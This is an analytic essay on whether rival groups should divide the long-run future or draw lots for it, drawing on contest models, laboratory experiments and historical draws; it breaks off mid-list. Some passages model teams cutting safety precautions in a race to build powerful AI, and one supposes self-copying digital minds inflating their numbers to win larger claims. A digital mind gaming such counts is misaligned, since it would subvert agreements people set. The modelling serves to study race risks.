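On this account, a lottery is a second-best solution for goods that can't be divided, and most of the future's resources can be. Suppose groups A and B have equal claims to 100 units and only 4 are hard to divide, perhaps because they include holy places that both groups want. Tossing a coin for everything would leave the loser 100 units behind. If the groups divided the other 96 units equally and tossed a coin for the last 4, the loser would be only 4 units behind. They might even remove that gap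 by giving the loser more of the other units. A lottery would then be necessary only if one group thought that nothing could make up for losing the holy places.

The conclusion changes if the groups have claims to the success of their projects rather than to resources. If each group has a project that needs 60 units, dividing the resources makes both fail, while a coin toss would let one succeed. Broome's account implies that the division is still perfectly fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they get equal amounts, even if they all get nothing. A race that destroyed the whole prize would be perfectly fair in the same sense. Broome would presumably say that there are other strong reasons to satisfy people's claims, and that these can outweigh fairness.

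*Fairness between competing claims* criticises Broome for making fairness depend only on how well people do relative to one another. If fairness also requires satisfying claims, wasting the future is unfair to both groups, and the coin toss between the two projects is fairer than a useless division. On the opposite view, chances matter only for breaking ties between options with equally fair results, so no lottery over control could be as fair as an equal division.

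When claims are unequal, fairness requires unequal shares, or a draw with unequal odds if the good can't be divided. It is hard to say why one group would have a stronger claim to distant galaxies than another. A group with an 80 percent chance of winning a race can probably insist on good terms, but its power doesn't give it a claim in Broome's sense. So a bargain based on relative power could be quite unfair even if both sides accept it, whether it gives them shares or chances.

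### How people treat chances in experiments

In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) used games to test whether people consider an equal chance as fair as an equal share of money. In one game, one player proposed an agreement and the other accepted or rejected it. Both gained by agreeing, but each preferred a different agreement. Responses followed a similar pattern whether the fair proposal available was an equal split or an unbiased random draw. In another game, a random draw selected the offer, and players accepted an unequal offer more readily if the draw was unbiased.

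Those results suggest that an equal chance can replace an equal share when someone has to decide whether to accept a deal. People are less generous with chances when they have to give up their own. In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) ran an experiment in Amsterdam with 128 participants. Half of them were "dictators", who could each keep ten tokens or give some to another player who had no say. In one version, each token was worth a tenth of a 20-euro prize. In another, each token gave its holder a 10 percent chance of the prize, and only one of the two players could win. A third version used separate draws, so that both players, one or neither could win.

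The version with a single winner tests whether people care only about results. One player must end up with 20 euros and the other with nothing, so a dictator who cares only about results and would rather win should keep every token. A dictator who cares only about fair chances should give the same number of tokens whether there is one draw or two.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 76 dictators at the University of Maryland. Each had 100 tokens, and the prize was 10 dollars. This table compares the average number of tokens dictators gave away. The Amsterdam figures cover only the 35 dictators who gave something away in the versions with money.

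| What the tokens represented | Amsterdam, out of 10 | Maryland, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2.43 | 21.1 |
| Chances, with only one winner | 1.34 | 18.2 |
| Chances, with separate draws | 1.98 | 16.3 |

In both experiments, many dictators gave away chances even when only one player could win, so they didn't care only about results. In Maryland, 43 percent did so, compared with 50 percent who gave money. Amsterdam dictators who had given money gave 45 percent fewer tokens when the tokens were chances with a single winner than when they were money. Selecting these people may exaggerate the drop, but the difference was also significant among all the Amsterdam dictators. In Maryland, the equivalent difference was not statistically significant.

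Brock and colleagues did find that people gave significantly less, an average of 15.6 tokens instead of 21.1, when they kept guaranteed money for themselves and could give the other player only a chance of winning some. They concluded that people probably care about both chances and results. In a 2016 comment, reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), Krawczyk and Le Lec offered two other explanations. Dictators might think that a 1 percent chance of 10 dollars is worth less than 10 cents to someone who dislikes risk. They might also have felt free to be selfish, because a player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator had been mean or the draw had been unlucky. In the Amsterdam experiment, the other player learned what the dictator had decided.

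People also differ in whether they care about fair chances or fair results. Krawczyk and Le Lec classified 32 percent of their more generous dictators as clearly concerned with chances and 15 percent as clearly concerned with results. Another 25 percent fitted both descriptions and 28 percent fitted neither. About half of all the dictators were completely selfish. *Social decisions under risk* (2008), a working paper on this kind of experiment, found that even people who shared chances hardly ever equalized expected payoffs.

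Very small chances can make people accept unequal results. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) studied the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The proposer has an advantage. When the weaker player had a 1 percent chance of becoming the proposer, offers were significantly lower than when that player had no chance, and players accepted them more often. A powerful group could therefore get a weak one to accept a lottery by offering it a tiny chance of winning, so acceptance isn't good evidence that a lottery is fair.

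The stakes in these experiments are far lower than in a draw for the long-run future. A student who loses 20 euros can go on living as before, whereas a group that lost the draw might have to live under its rival's rules forever. The experiments show that many people attach some value to a fair chance, but they can't show how much of the future people would think it fair to risk on one.

### Who has an equal claim

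Giving every group an equal chance differs from giving every person an equal chance when the groups differ in size. Suppose 6 billion people share A's values and 2 billion share B's. If groups count equally, each gets 50 units or a 50 percent chance, so each B supporter's portion is three times as large as each A supporter's. If people count equally, A gets 75 units or a 75 percent chance. Drawing one person's vote at random would also give A a 75 percent chance.

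Broome's idea that claims are owed to particular people favours counting people. Counting people also avoids rewarding groups for splitting up. If every group had an equal claim, A could divide into two groups with slightly different values and increase its combined share from a half to two-thirds. But it has a similar weakness if groups can increase their numbers quickly. A group of digital minds that could copy themselves might soon outnumber everyone else, so the parties would need to agree on a date for the count and on who qualifies.

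People may also have much weaker claims to control others than to control resources. A patient who loses a draw for a kidney doesn't have to obey the winner, but someone who loses a lottery over control might have to, because the winner's values would govern where the loser lives. If nobody has a claim to rule other people against their will, an equal chance of doing so doesn't satisfy any claim. Guaranteed shares have a milder version of this problem, because each group's territory will include members who disagree with its leaders, and the group's share doesn't guarantee anything to a particular member.

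Nearly everyone affected by the choice hasn't been born yet, so they hold neither a ticket nor a share. Dividing the future can make today's groups more equal while making future people less equal. Suppose group A would give everyone in its territory a life worth 10 points and group B would give everyone a life worth 4. If the groups divide the future equally and have equal populations, half of future people get 10 points and half get 4. If the groups instead draw lots for everything with equal chances, all future people get 10 or all get 4. The expected average is 7 either way, but future people are equal to one another only under the lottery. Letting people move would reduce the inequality under a division, since those born in B's territory could leave for A's, whereas they would have nowhere else to go if B had won a lottery.

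It is also unclear what a fair chance would mean for future people, because who is born will depend on who governs. Someone who will exist only if B wins never had a chance of living under A. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. It makes it hard to say the draw treated such a person unfairly, even if B's rule is much worse than A's would have been.

Today's groups could try to act as trustees for future people, but they would have trouble deciding how many each group represents. Most people in A's territory might hold A's values only because they grew up there. Future people might instead have claims against whoever governs them, such as a claim not to be enslaved. Giving their ancestors a lottery ticket or a share wouldn't satisfy such a claim, so the groups would have to write the protection into either agreement.

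## How each arrangement changes the race for control

Racing for control wastes effort and tempts the competitors to take risks. An agreement made beforehand can prevent this if the competitors can't improve their terms by racing. That condition matters more than whether the agreement promises a lottery or guaranteed shares.

### A quarter of the prize each

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such races, in which a side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. Suppose A and B compete for the usual 100 units and pay for their efforts in the same units. If A spends a and B spends b, A's expected gain is

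100a/(a + b) − a.

Spending one more unit raises A's chance of winning by about b/(a + b)², which is worth 100b/(a + b)² units to a risk-neutral group. A spends more until that benefit falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. B does the same, so the two spend equal amounts. Setting b equal to a gives 100/(4a) = 1, so each spends 25 units, a quarter of the prize. Each wins 50 on average and is left with 25. If B spends 25 but A spends 16 or 36, A is left with about 23 on average.

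Total waste rises with the number of competitors. Each of N equal rivals spends (N − 1)/N² of the prize, according to the formula in Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*. Four rivals together spend 75 of the 100 units, and ten spend 90.

Now suppose that nobody wins outright and A instead receives a fraction a/(a + b) of the prize. A's gain is the same as before, except that it is now certain. Risk-neutral rivals therefore spend 25 units each again, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) point out in *Economics of Conflict*. Promising to divide the future doesn't make these rivals spend less if their shares depend on how hard they race.

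If the groups commit in advance to a fair coin toss or an equal division, they have no reason to spend anything on the race, because effort gains them nothing. Either arrangement is worth 50 units to each group, twice what the race is worth.

### Terms that follow power

Under many peaceful settlements, the rivals would keep arming. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, each side can use its resources to make weapons or goods, and both sides claim all the goods. They arm first and then either fight or agree on a division. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of resources and a war would destroy a fifth of the goods. The last row of this table adds terms that the sides fix before they arm.

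| How they settle the dispute | Each side's spending on weapons | What each side gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 40 |
| Division in proportion to weapons | 50 | 50 |
| Division that shares the savings from avoiding war equally | 44 | 56 |
| Equal shares or a fair draw, fixed beforehand | 0 | 100 |

Dividing the goods in proportion to weapons prevents the destruction but leaves the arms race unchanged. Sharing the savings equally reduces the arms race a little, because weapons then affect only part of each side's share, and that part shrinks as war becomes more destructive. If war would destroy four-fifths of the goods, each side would spend only about 17 units on weapons under this rule.

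Terms that follow power also reward arming over producing goods. In the same model, a side four times as productive as its equally well-resourced rival wins only a third of the time, because it gives up more goods for every weapon it makes.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, compared three bargaining rules and found that rivals arm less when a rule depends less on what each side would get from war. The Nash bargaining solution, used earlier to predict what A and B would agree on, always leads to some arming in their model. It measures each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, so each side has a reason to improve that fallback before the talks. When there was little to gain from trade, the best rule was equal sacrifice, under which both sides give up the same amount compared with the best outcome they could hope for.

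Trade can make a division reduce the incentive to race for control much more than a draw would. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, war ends trade. If the two countries' products are different enough, each would rather have half the disputed resource and a trading partner than all of it and no partner. Neither would then want to win everything, whether by a race or a lottery. But groups with linear values may not have much to offer each other, for the reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for doubting hybrids.

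Renegotiating every few years can be worse than having no agreement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two equal rivals who can either make a deal now and another later, arming before each one, or fight once, with the winner keeping everything afterwards. Fighting once spares the winner a second arms race. If both periods matter equally and an extra weapon has the same effect as in the basic race, both sides prefer to fight when war would destroy less than a fifth of the prize.

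### Rivals who dislike risk

Chowdhury and colleagues note that when rivals divide the prize in proportion to effort, their attitudes to risk don't affect what they spend, since there is no gamble. When there is a single winner, economic theory doesn't settle whether risk-averse rivals spend more or less than others. Extra spending makes defeat less likely but also makes it worse, because the loser doesn't get the money back. In most experiments, risk-averse people spend less.

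That reasoning assumes that the rivals compete for the same kind of resource they spend. In a race for the long-run future, they would spend today's money and talent to win galaxies. Each additional galaxy might matter less to a group than the one before, even if each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome. Suppose controlling everything is worth 100 points to each of two groups, controlling a fraction x is worth 100√x points, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 point.

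| Arrangement | Each group's spending, in points | What each has left, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Race with one winner | 25 | 25 |
| Shares in proportion to effort | 18 | 53 |
| Fair draw, fixed beforehand | 0 | 50 |
| Equal shares, fixed beforehand | 0 | 71 |

Shares reduce spending on competition in this example even when the size of each share depends on effort. An extra percentage point of chance is always worth 1 point, but an extra percent of the resources is worth only about 0.7 points to a group that already has half. These groups would even have a slight preference for a division they had to compete for over a coin toss they didn't. So if an agreement leaves some room for competition, as most agreements probably would, risk-averse groups will compete less under shares than under a lottery.

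Dividing the future into shares does not reduce competition between groups with squared utility. If shares were allotted in proportion to effort, each group would still put 25 points of effort into competing for them, and would end up with no net benefit.

### Contests in the laboratory

People also seem to compete less for shares than for a single prize when the theory predicts no difference. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) paired 144 students at Purdue University in repeated contests for a prize worth $2.50. Each student played 20 rounds of three contests. In one, the better performer won. In another, a lottery picked the winner, with each student's chance equal to their share of the pair's total performance. The third divided the prize in the same proportions.

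A student's performance was their effort multiplied by a random number, and the random number varied more in half of the sessions. Each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, so students should in theory spend less in the lottery and the divided-prize contest than in the basic Tullock contest. This table shows average spending per student for a prize of 100, calculated from average payoffs.

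| Contest | Predicted, less luck | Actual, less luck | Predicted, more luck | Actual, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer wins | 50 | 43 | 25 | 29 |
| Lottery | 12 | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Divided prize | 12 | 23 | 10 | 21 |

The students put in significantly less effort for a divided prize than in the lottery, but they still spent about twice as much as predicted. This surprised Cason and colleagues, because earlier experiments with divided prizes, including one by Shupp, Sheremeta, Schmidt and Walker (2013), had usually found behaviour close to the prediction. If a small lead is enough to decide everything, a race to build the first superintelligent AI might be more like the contest that the better performer wins. When luck mattered less, dividing the prize cut spending by almost half compared with that contest.

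Some of the extra spending probably comes from wanting to win for its own sake. When Cason and colleagues offered a contest with no prize, almost 60 percent of the students still paid something to try to win. Those who paid more also tended to put more effort into the other contests, especially the lottery. Governments and companies may also care about winning, and a division gives them less of a victory to enjoy.

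Chowdhury and colleagues ran contests between groups of four students at the University of East Anglia, with a prize worth £2. Dividing the prize in proportion to effort, rather than awarding it by lottery, significantly reduced effort above the predicted level only when each further unit of effort cost more than the last. In that case, the excess was roughly three times as large under the lottery. When every unit cost the same, the difference was not statistically significant. In three of the four versions of the contest, the students lost money on average.

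The students in these two experiments had to take part, but when people can stay out, dividing the prize can have the opposite effect. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found that proportional prizes drew more contestants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, because they discouraged weaker contestants less. A promise to divide the future according to each project's progress might therefore bring in groups that would otherwise have stayed out. None of these experiments tested shares that the contestants' efforts couldn't change.

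### Enmity and safety

A race to build powerful AI may do more harm by leading teams to neglect safety than by wasting money. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will avoid causing a disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus level of safety builds the first AI, so teams can get ahead by dropping precautions.

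Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Reducing safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity is high, but also makes its victory more dangerous. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the balance is at a safety level of

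s = μ/(en),

where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues take the enmity as given and suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Guaranteeing the loser a share would also reduce it. Suppose two teams agree that the loser will receive a fraction g of the resources and the winner the rest. If their values are linear and neither minds how the other uses its share, losing is worth g/(1 − g) times as much as winning. The enmity is then 1 − g/(1 − g). With square-root utility, it is 1 − √(g/(1 − g)). This table shows the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 0.5.

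| Loser's guaranteed share | Enmity, linear values | Risk of disaster | Enmity, square-root utility | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 72% | 0.67 | 62.5% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 62.5% | 0.42 | 41% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 25% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Promising the loser a tenth of the future barely makes the race safer if both teams value resources linearly. It helps more if the teams are risk-averse. If 1 percent of the resources were enough to satisfy a team completely, guaranteeing it that much would remove its enmity.

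A fair draw held after the race would also reduce enmity to zero, regardless of the teams' attitudes to risk. Each team's chance of governing would be the same no matter which team built the AI, so neither would gain by dropping precautions. The builder would have to hand over control if it lost the draw.

The teams still have different amounts to lose in a disaster under the two arrangements. With square-root utility, an equal share is worth 0.71 and a fair draw 0.5, so these teams would give up more to prevent an accident if they expected to divide the future. This makes no difference in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because speed is the only thing a team gives up for safety.

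A team's enmity could also be greater than 1, meaning it would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues leave such teams out of their model. If its values were linear, such a team would still prefer an equal division or a fair draw to a disaster if its enmity was below 2, because the value of its own half share or half chance would outweigh its dislike of the rival's.

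Basing the terms on each team's power could also be dangerous because the teams would have to find out how capable each of them was. Armstrong and colleagues found that this kind of information can increase the risk of disaster. For example, if two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ is 2, the risk in their model is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. Teams could agree on equal terms without measuring their capabilities.

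### What a leader would accept

A group that is ahead has less reason to accept equal terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest in which one side has an advantage even if both spend the same amount. Suppose A would win with probability q at equal spending. If both groups are risk-neutral, each spends 100q(1 − q) units, which leaves A with an average of 100q² and B with 100(1 − q)². Neither group will accept terms worth less than the average it would get from the contest.

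| A's chance of winning | Each side's spending | Least A will accept | Least B will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| 70% | 21 | 49 | 9 |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |

A will accept a fair coin toss or an equal share if its chance of winning the race is at most about 71 percent. Above that, it will insist on better terms, but they can be less favourable than its odds. If A has an 80 percent chance, for example, both groups would prefer a 70–30 lottery or division to racing.

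A would settle for 64 units before spending its 16, but would demand 80 afterward because settling can't recover what it has spent. As in Forethought's example, a risk-averse leader would accept an equal share more readily than a coin toss.

Terms of 70–30 reflect A's power, but they don't encourage either side to compete if later events can't change them. An agreement can still encourage competition before it is made, if both sides know it is coming. If talks next year were going to set the odds by the balance of power at the time, each group would have a year to improve its position.

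Basing the terms on how many people hold each group's values would remove that incentive, but a small group with a large lead would probably refuse. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning the race but only a quarter of people held its values, it would be giving up a race worth 64 units for terms worth 25.

### Multiplying groups to get more

Allocating tickets or shares by the number of groups or people can start a different race, to add more of them. Suppose the agreement gives every group an equal number of lottery tickets, and anyone can set up a new group at a cost of 1 unit. If A's supporters have a groups and B's have b, A's side wins with probability a/(a + b). This is Tullock's formula again, so each side would spend 25 units setting up 25 groups and still have only an even chance. Equal shares for every group would have the same result if both sides were risk-neutral.

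Counting people would start the same race among groups of digital minds that can copy themselves. The agreed date for the count would have to be in the past, since a future date would give them time to make more copies.

Risk-averse groups have more to gain from such tricks in a lottery than in a division. If A splits in two, it raises its combined portion from a half to two-thirds. On the square-root scale used earlier, that increase is worth about 17 points to A when the groups draw lots and about 11 when they divide the resources.

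In a real race, A would gain nothing by splitting up, because in Tullock's formula its chance of winning depends on its total effort, however many teams it has. It would do worse if its two halves competed with each other. Three independent rivals are left with about 11 units each, so A's halves would have about 22 between them, instead of the 25 A would have had without splitting.

Giving every group an equal ticket or share also discourages mergers. If two of three groups merged, their combined portion would fall from two-thirds to a half. Yet mergers could make an AI race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if no team knows any team's capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 90 percent with five teams and 75 percent with two. The agreement could avoid discouraging mergers by letting groups that merge add their tickets or shares together.

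## Whether the deal holds once the outcome is known

No court can enforce an agreement between rivals for control of the long-run future, so they will keep it only while that suits them better than breaking it. If they draw lots, the losing group has to give up everything, perhaps while it still has the means to resist. Guaranteed shares leave every group with something, but one group may later become strong enough to take the rest.

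### Why a lottery could replace a war

Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight even though fighting wastes resources. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, the stakes may be indivisible, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are a case of the inability to commit.

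In Fearon's example of the 100 dollars, both sides did better by tossing a coin than by fighting. Powell points out that two sides competing for a throne, or anything else that can't be divided, would also do better by drawing lots with the same odds of winning as in a war.

Drawing lots can replace any costly way of settling a dispute, provided both sides agree on the odds. Even states that enjoy risk would prefer the draw, because it is the same gamble without the cost. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He thinks that if states fight over a throne when they could have drawn lots for it, it must be because they didn't trust the loser to accept the result.

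If he is right, rivals can find an agreement that is better for them than fighting, whether they are competing for galaxies, which are easy to divide, or for a throne, which is not. Divisibility therefore matters less than it first seems, and the hard part is finding an agreement that they will keep.

### A test for breaking the deal

The whole prize is worth 1. A group that tries to overturn the deal and take everything has a chance q of success and loses c in the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so fighting is worth q − c. The loser of a draw has nothing, so it fights if q − c > 0. A group with a guaranteed share s would risk that share, so it fights only if q − c > s.

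This table applies the test when c is 0.2 and the guaranteed share is half.

| Chance of overturning the deal | Value of fighting | Loser of the draw | Holder of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.15 | Submits | Keeps the deal |
| 50% | 0.3 | Fights | Keeps the deal |
| 80% | 0.6 | Fights | Breaks the deal |

The loser fights if its chance of winning is above 20 percent, while the holder of half fights only if its chance is above 70 percent. Two equal rivals who have just tossed a coin are in the middle row, so the loser will fight. Once the winner has taken control of the resources, the loser's chance might fall to 5 percent, in which case it would submit. The bottom row could describe two shareholders many years later, after one has become much stronger.

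Between equal rivals, the loser of a draw will accept the result without being forced to only if fighting would cause it losses worth at least half the whole prize. An equal division between them holds if fighting would cause them any losses at all.

Whether the loser obeys also depends on what it would lose in a war. In Powell's own version of the test, war destroys a fraction of the prize, so only the victor bears the loss. A loser left with nothing would then fight however small its chance of winning. It has a reason to submit only if war also threatens something else it values, such as its people's lives.

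Risk aversion makes a division more stable but doesn't affect the stability of a draw. Suppose having everything is worth 1, having nothing is worth 0, and fighting lowers a party's utility by 0.2. For a risk-averse party with square-root utility, half the resources are worth 0.71, so it breaks a deal that gives it half only if its chance of winning is above 91 percent. For a risk-seeking party with squared utility, half is worth 0.25, so it will fight at even odds. The loser of a draw has nothing and could win everything, and these are worth the same on both scales, so its decision doesn't change.

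### One dangerous moment or many

The loser of a draw might break the deal at any point between the announcement of the result and the winner taking firm control. This period could be very short if the rivals had jointly built an AI system that made the draw and immediately began to act on the winner's values, because the loser would have nothing to hand over. Both groups would have to trust the system completely before switching it on.

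If the groups drew lots before anyone had built such a system, the danger could last for years. The loser would have to give up its research while the winner caught up or pulled ahead, and might be tempted to continue in secret.

Waiting until one group has built the AI creates a different problem, because that group may be able to overturn the result. Suppose A then has a 95 percent chance of overturning any result it doesn't like, but fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2. If A wins a fair toss, it gets everything, worth 1. If it loses, it fights, for an expected payoff of 0.75. A's average is therefore 0.875, and B's is at most 0.025. Even with a fair toss, B has only a 2.5 percent chance of governing, since it must win both the toss and the fight.

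A division has to survive every later change in the balance of power. Suppose a draw has a 30 percent chance of ending in a fight, while a division has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in each generation. The division is safer at first, but after 36 generations it is more likely than the draw to have failed. If the risk halves with each generation, perhaps because the groups spread out and become harder to attack, the division's risk of ever collapsing is only about 2 percent. If a settlement is meant to last for billions of years, its risk of collapse therefore has to keep falling, however small it is at first.

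### When power shifts

A group can break a division because it has become stronger or because it expects to become weaker. Powell shows how an expected decline can lead a group to attack even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

Suppose A and B divide a new harvest every year, and each harvest is worth 5 percent less to them than the one before because it comes later. The winner of a war would get all the harvests, but the war would destroy a fifth of each. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war today, but B's chance will rise to 80 percent next year.

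If A attacks now, it can expect 40 percent of every harvest (half of the four-fifths that survive), worth 8 of this year's harvests in total. B could offer A this year's entire harvest to keep the peace. From next year, however, B will be able to get 64 percent by fighting and won't settle for less, so A can count on 36 percent at most. B's best believable offer is therefore worth 7.84 harvests, so A attacks. Both would do better if B could commit to taking less than its future strength would allow, but A has no reason to believe such a promise.

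The speed of the change matters. If B's chance rose to 65 percent next year and 80 percent the year after, B could give A two whole harvests before B became too strong. The offer would then be worth 8.45, and A would accept it. Powell concludes that shifts in power lead to war when they are both large and rapid. An intelligence explosion could be such a shift.

He finds the same problem when rivals bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. The resources of the future would be a source of power too. This makes the result of a draw more likely to hold once the winner has taken over, because the loser no longer has the means to fight. It can also make a division more likely to hold. If every group's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resources, a group with linear values never gains by fighting, whatever its share.

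Groups may use their shares differently, though. If A and B each hold half but A spends three times as much on weapons, Tullock's formula gives A a 75 percent chance of winning. In the example where fighting costs 0.2, that is enough for A to break the deal and attack B, which spent more of its share on what it values.

A large advantage from striking first can be just as dangerous. Suppose two groups are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Each would then prefer attacking to keeping its half, and each would know that the other did too.

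### The cost of guarding a share

Shareholders may also have to keep spending resources to defend their shares. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that fighting once can use fewer resources than arming before every new round of talks. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) studies the same problem for two states that can trade only while at peace.

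Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that peace is more likely to last if war is very destructive or if the states don't care much about the future. They mention an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas that supports the second prediction.

Groups bargaining over the next billion years would presumably care a great deal about that future. In many theories of cooperation, such patience helps because patient rivals have more to lose if cooperation ends. In this model, patience also makes them more willing to accept a one-time loss to get rid of each other.

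The earlier test can account for guarding. If guarding a share uses up g, keeping the deal is worth only s − g, and the shareholder fights if q − c > s − g. If the share is half the resources, c is 0.2 and g is 0.1, the shareholder breaks the deal when its chance of winning is above 60 percent, compared with 70 percent without guarding. If g is more than 0.2, even equal rivals will fight. A draw has the advantage that the winner has no rival to guard against once the handover is complete.

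Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that two countries can keep the peace without any weapons if their goods are different enough and their resources are fairly equal. If the gains from trade are small and war is only moderately destructive, only an armed peace is possible, and it lasts only between states with rather unequal resources. Equal states spend the most on arms, so they have the most to save by fighting. Rivals may therefore find an equal division the easiest to agree on but one of the most expensive to maintain.

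### Coin tosses in the laboratory

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested whether rivals will agree to a binding coin toss. They recruited 180 students at a private American university and paired them in contests for a prize worth 4 dollars, or 100 units of the experiment's currency. Each student's chance of winning depended on how much both spent, as in Tullock's formula, but one player in each pair was stronger. Each unit that player spent counted 1.5 times as much as the other's in some sessions and 4 times as much in others. The students played 30 rounds and changed roles and partners after 15.

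In half of the sessions, the players could agree to toss a fair coin before spending anything. If either refused, they had to compete. The toss was worth an average of 50 units to each player. Competing was worth 36 units to the stronger player in the more equal contest and 64 in the less equal one, after subtracting what that player should spend. In theory, the stronger player should always agree to the toss in the more equal contest and always refuse it in the less equal one.

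The table shows what happened. The refusal rates come from an earlier manuscript of the study, *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014).

| | Strength ratio 1.5 to 1 | Strength ratio 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of conflict with the coin | 0% | 100% |
| Actual rate of conflict with the coin | 40% | 63% |
| Stronger player refused the toss | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker player refused the toss | 13% | 6% |
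| Units left out of 100, no coin available | 45 | 55 |
| Units left out of 100, coin available | 76 | 76 |

The coin prevented many fights, including some that the theory predicted would still happen. But players who should have gained by tossing still fought in 40 percent of rounds. Kimbrough and colleagues argue that neither generosity nor dislike of risk can explain both results, because each would have reduced fighting in both kinds of contest. They suggest that players made mistakes, and that the stronger player gained fairly little by choosing correctly, an average of 14 units in either case. With practice, stronger players in the less equal contests refused the toss more often, as the theory predicts.

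In this experiment, a computer carried out the result, so the loser could not refuse it. The manuscript compares the coin to the Oracle at Delphi, which ancient Greek cities consulted about their disputes, and raises the question of why Athens would accept a ruling in favour of Sparta. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that Greek cities obeyed partly because they thought the answer came from a god, and partly because they had to keep dealing with one another and the Oracle. Neither reason would do much to persuade a group to accept that it had permanently lost control of the future.

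In a later experiment, reported in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2015), players unhappy with the result could ignore it and fight, but people often kept to it. In some versions, players had to opt in to the peaceful procedure. When joining cost something, the pairs that joined were much less likely to break their commitment, but when it was free, choosing to join made less difference.

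One possible explanation is that people who intend to break a promise won't pay to make it. A costly ceremony or deposit might then show which groups are serious about a draw. But Kimbrough and colleagues found more conflict overall when there was an entry fee than when the procedure was free or compulsory. And if two rivals are racing for control and one won't pay, the other can't choose a more trustworthy rival instead.

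The students' reasons for keeping their word may not apply to a draw for the whole future. A student might give up a few dollars to avoid feeling slightly guilty about breaking a promise, but a government that believes its rival's values would ruin the universe could feel obliged to break its promise.

### Draws for real offices

Officials sometimes draw lots for political power. In November 2017, David Yancey, a Republican, and Shelly Simonds, a Democrat, ran for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates. A recount put Simonds ahead by one vote, but a court then counted a disputed ballot for Yancey, tying the race at 11,608 votes each. In January 2018, the chairman of the state elections board drew one of two film canisters from a bowl. It contained Yancey's name, and his party kept control of the chamber by 51 seats to 49. Simonds conceded a few days later, and in 2019 she ran against him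 again and won.

Simonds easily passes the test for submission. She had practically no chance of taking the seat by force, trying would have ruined her career, and she could run again in less than two years. The law set the procedure for a tie, and the state had courts and police to enforce it. A lottery over control of the future would have to work without any of these conditions.

A draw in medieval Japan was closer to that situation. When the former shogun Ashikaga Yoshimochi was dying in 1428, his son was already dead and he refused to choose a successor. His leading vassals agreed to draw lots among his four younger brothers, who had all entered Buddhist religious life. They drew the lots at a shrine to the god Hachiman. The winner left the priesthood and ruled as Ashikaga Yoshinori.

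The draw made Yoshinori shogun without an immediate war, but some powerful people never accepted him. His relative Ashikaga Mochiuji, who governed eastern Japan from Kamakura, had wanted the position but hadn't been a candidate. Mochiuji defied Yoshinori for years, until the shogun's forces defeated him and he killed himself in 1439. Yoshinori's rule was harsh, and in 1441 a vassal who feared for his own lands had him murdered at a banquet.

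Mochiuji had his own army, so he had a much better chance of overturning the result than a defeated candidate in Virginia. He also hadn't agreed to the draw, and an agreement between other groups gives an excluded group no reason to obey. Historians still argue about whether the priests and vassals rigged the lots. Even if the draw was fair, a losing side that suspects cheating has a good excuse to fight.

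### A draw that nobody can rig

Two groups that don't trust each other can make a fair draw without a bowl or a priest. In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people could toss a coin over the telephone. The usual method today, *commit and reveal*, relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any message into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the fingerprint to the message, or how to find two messages with the same one. The draw has four steps:

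1. Each group secretly chooses a random number from 0 to 99 and a long string of random characters.
2. Each publishes the fingerprint of its number and string together.
3. After both fingerprints are public, each group publishes its number and string, and the other recalculates the fingerprint to make sure they haven't changed.
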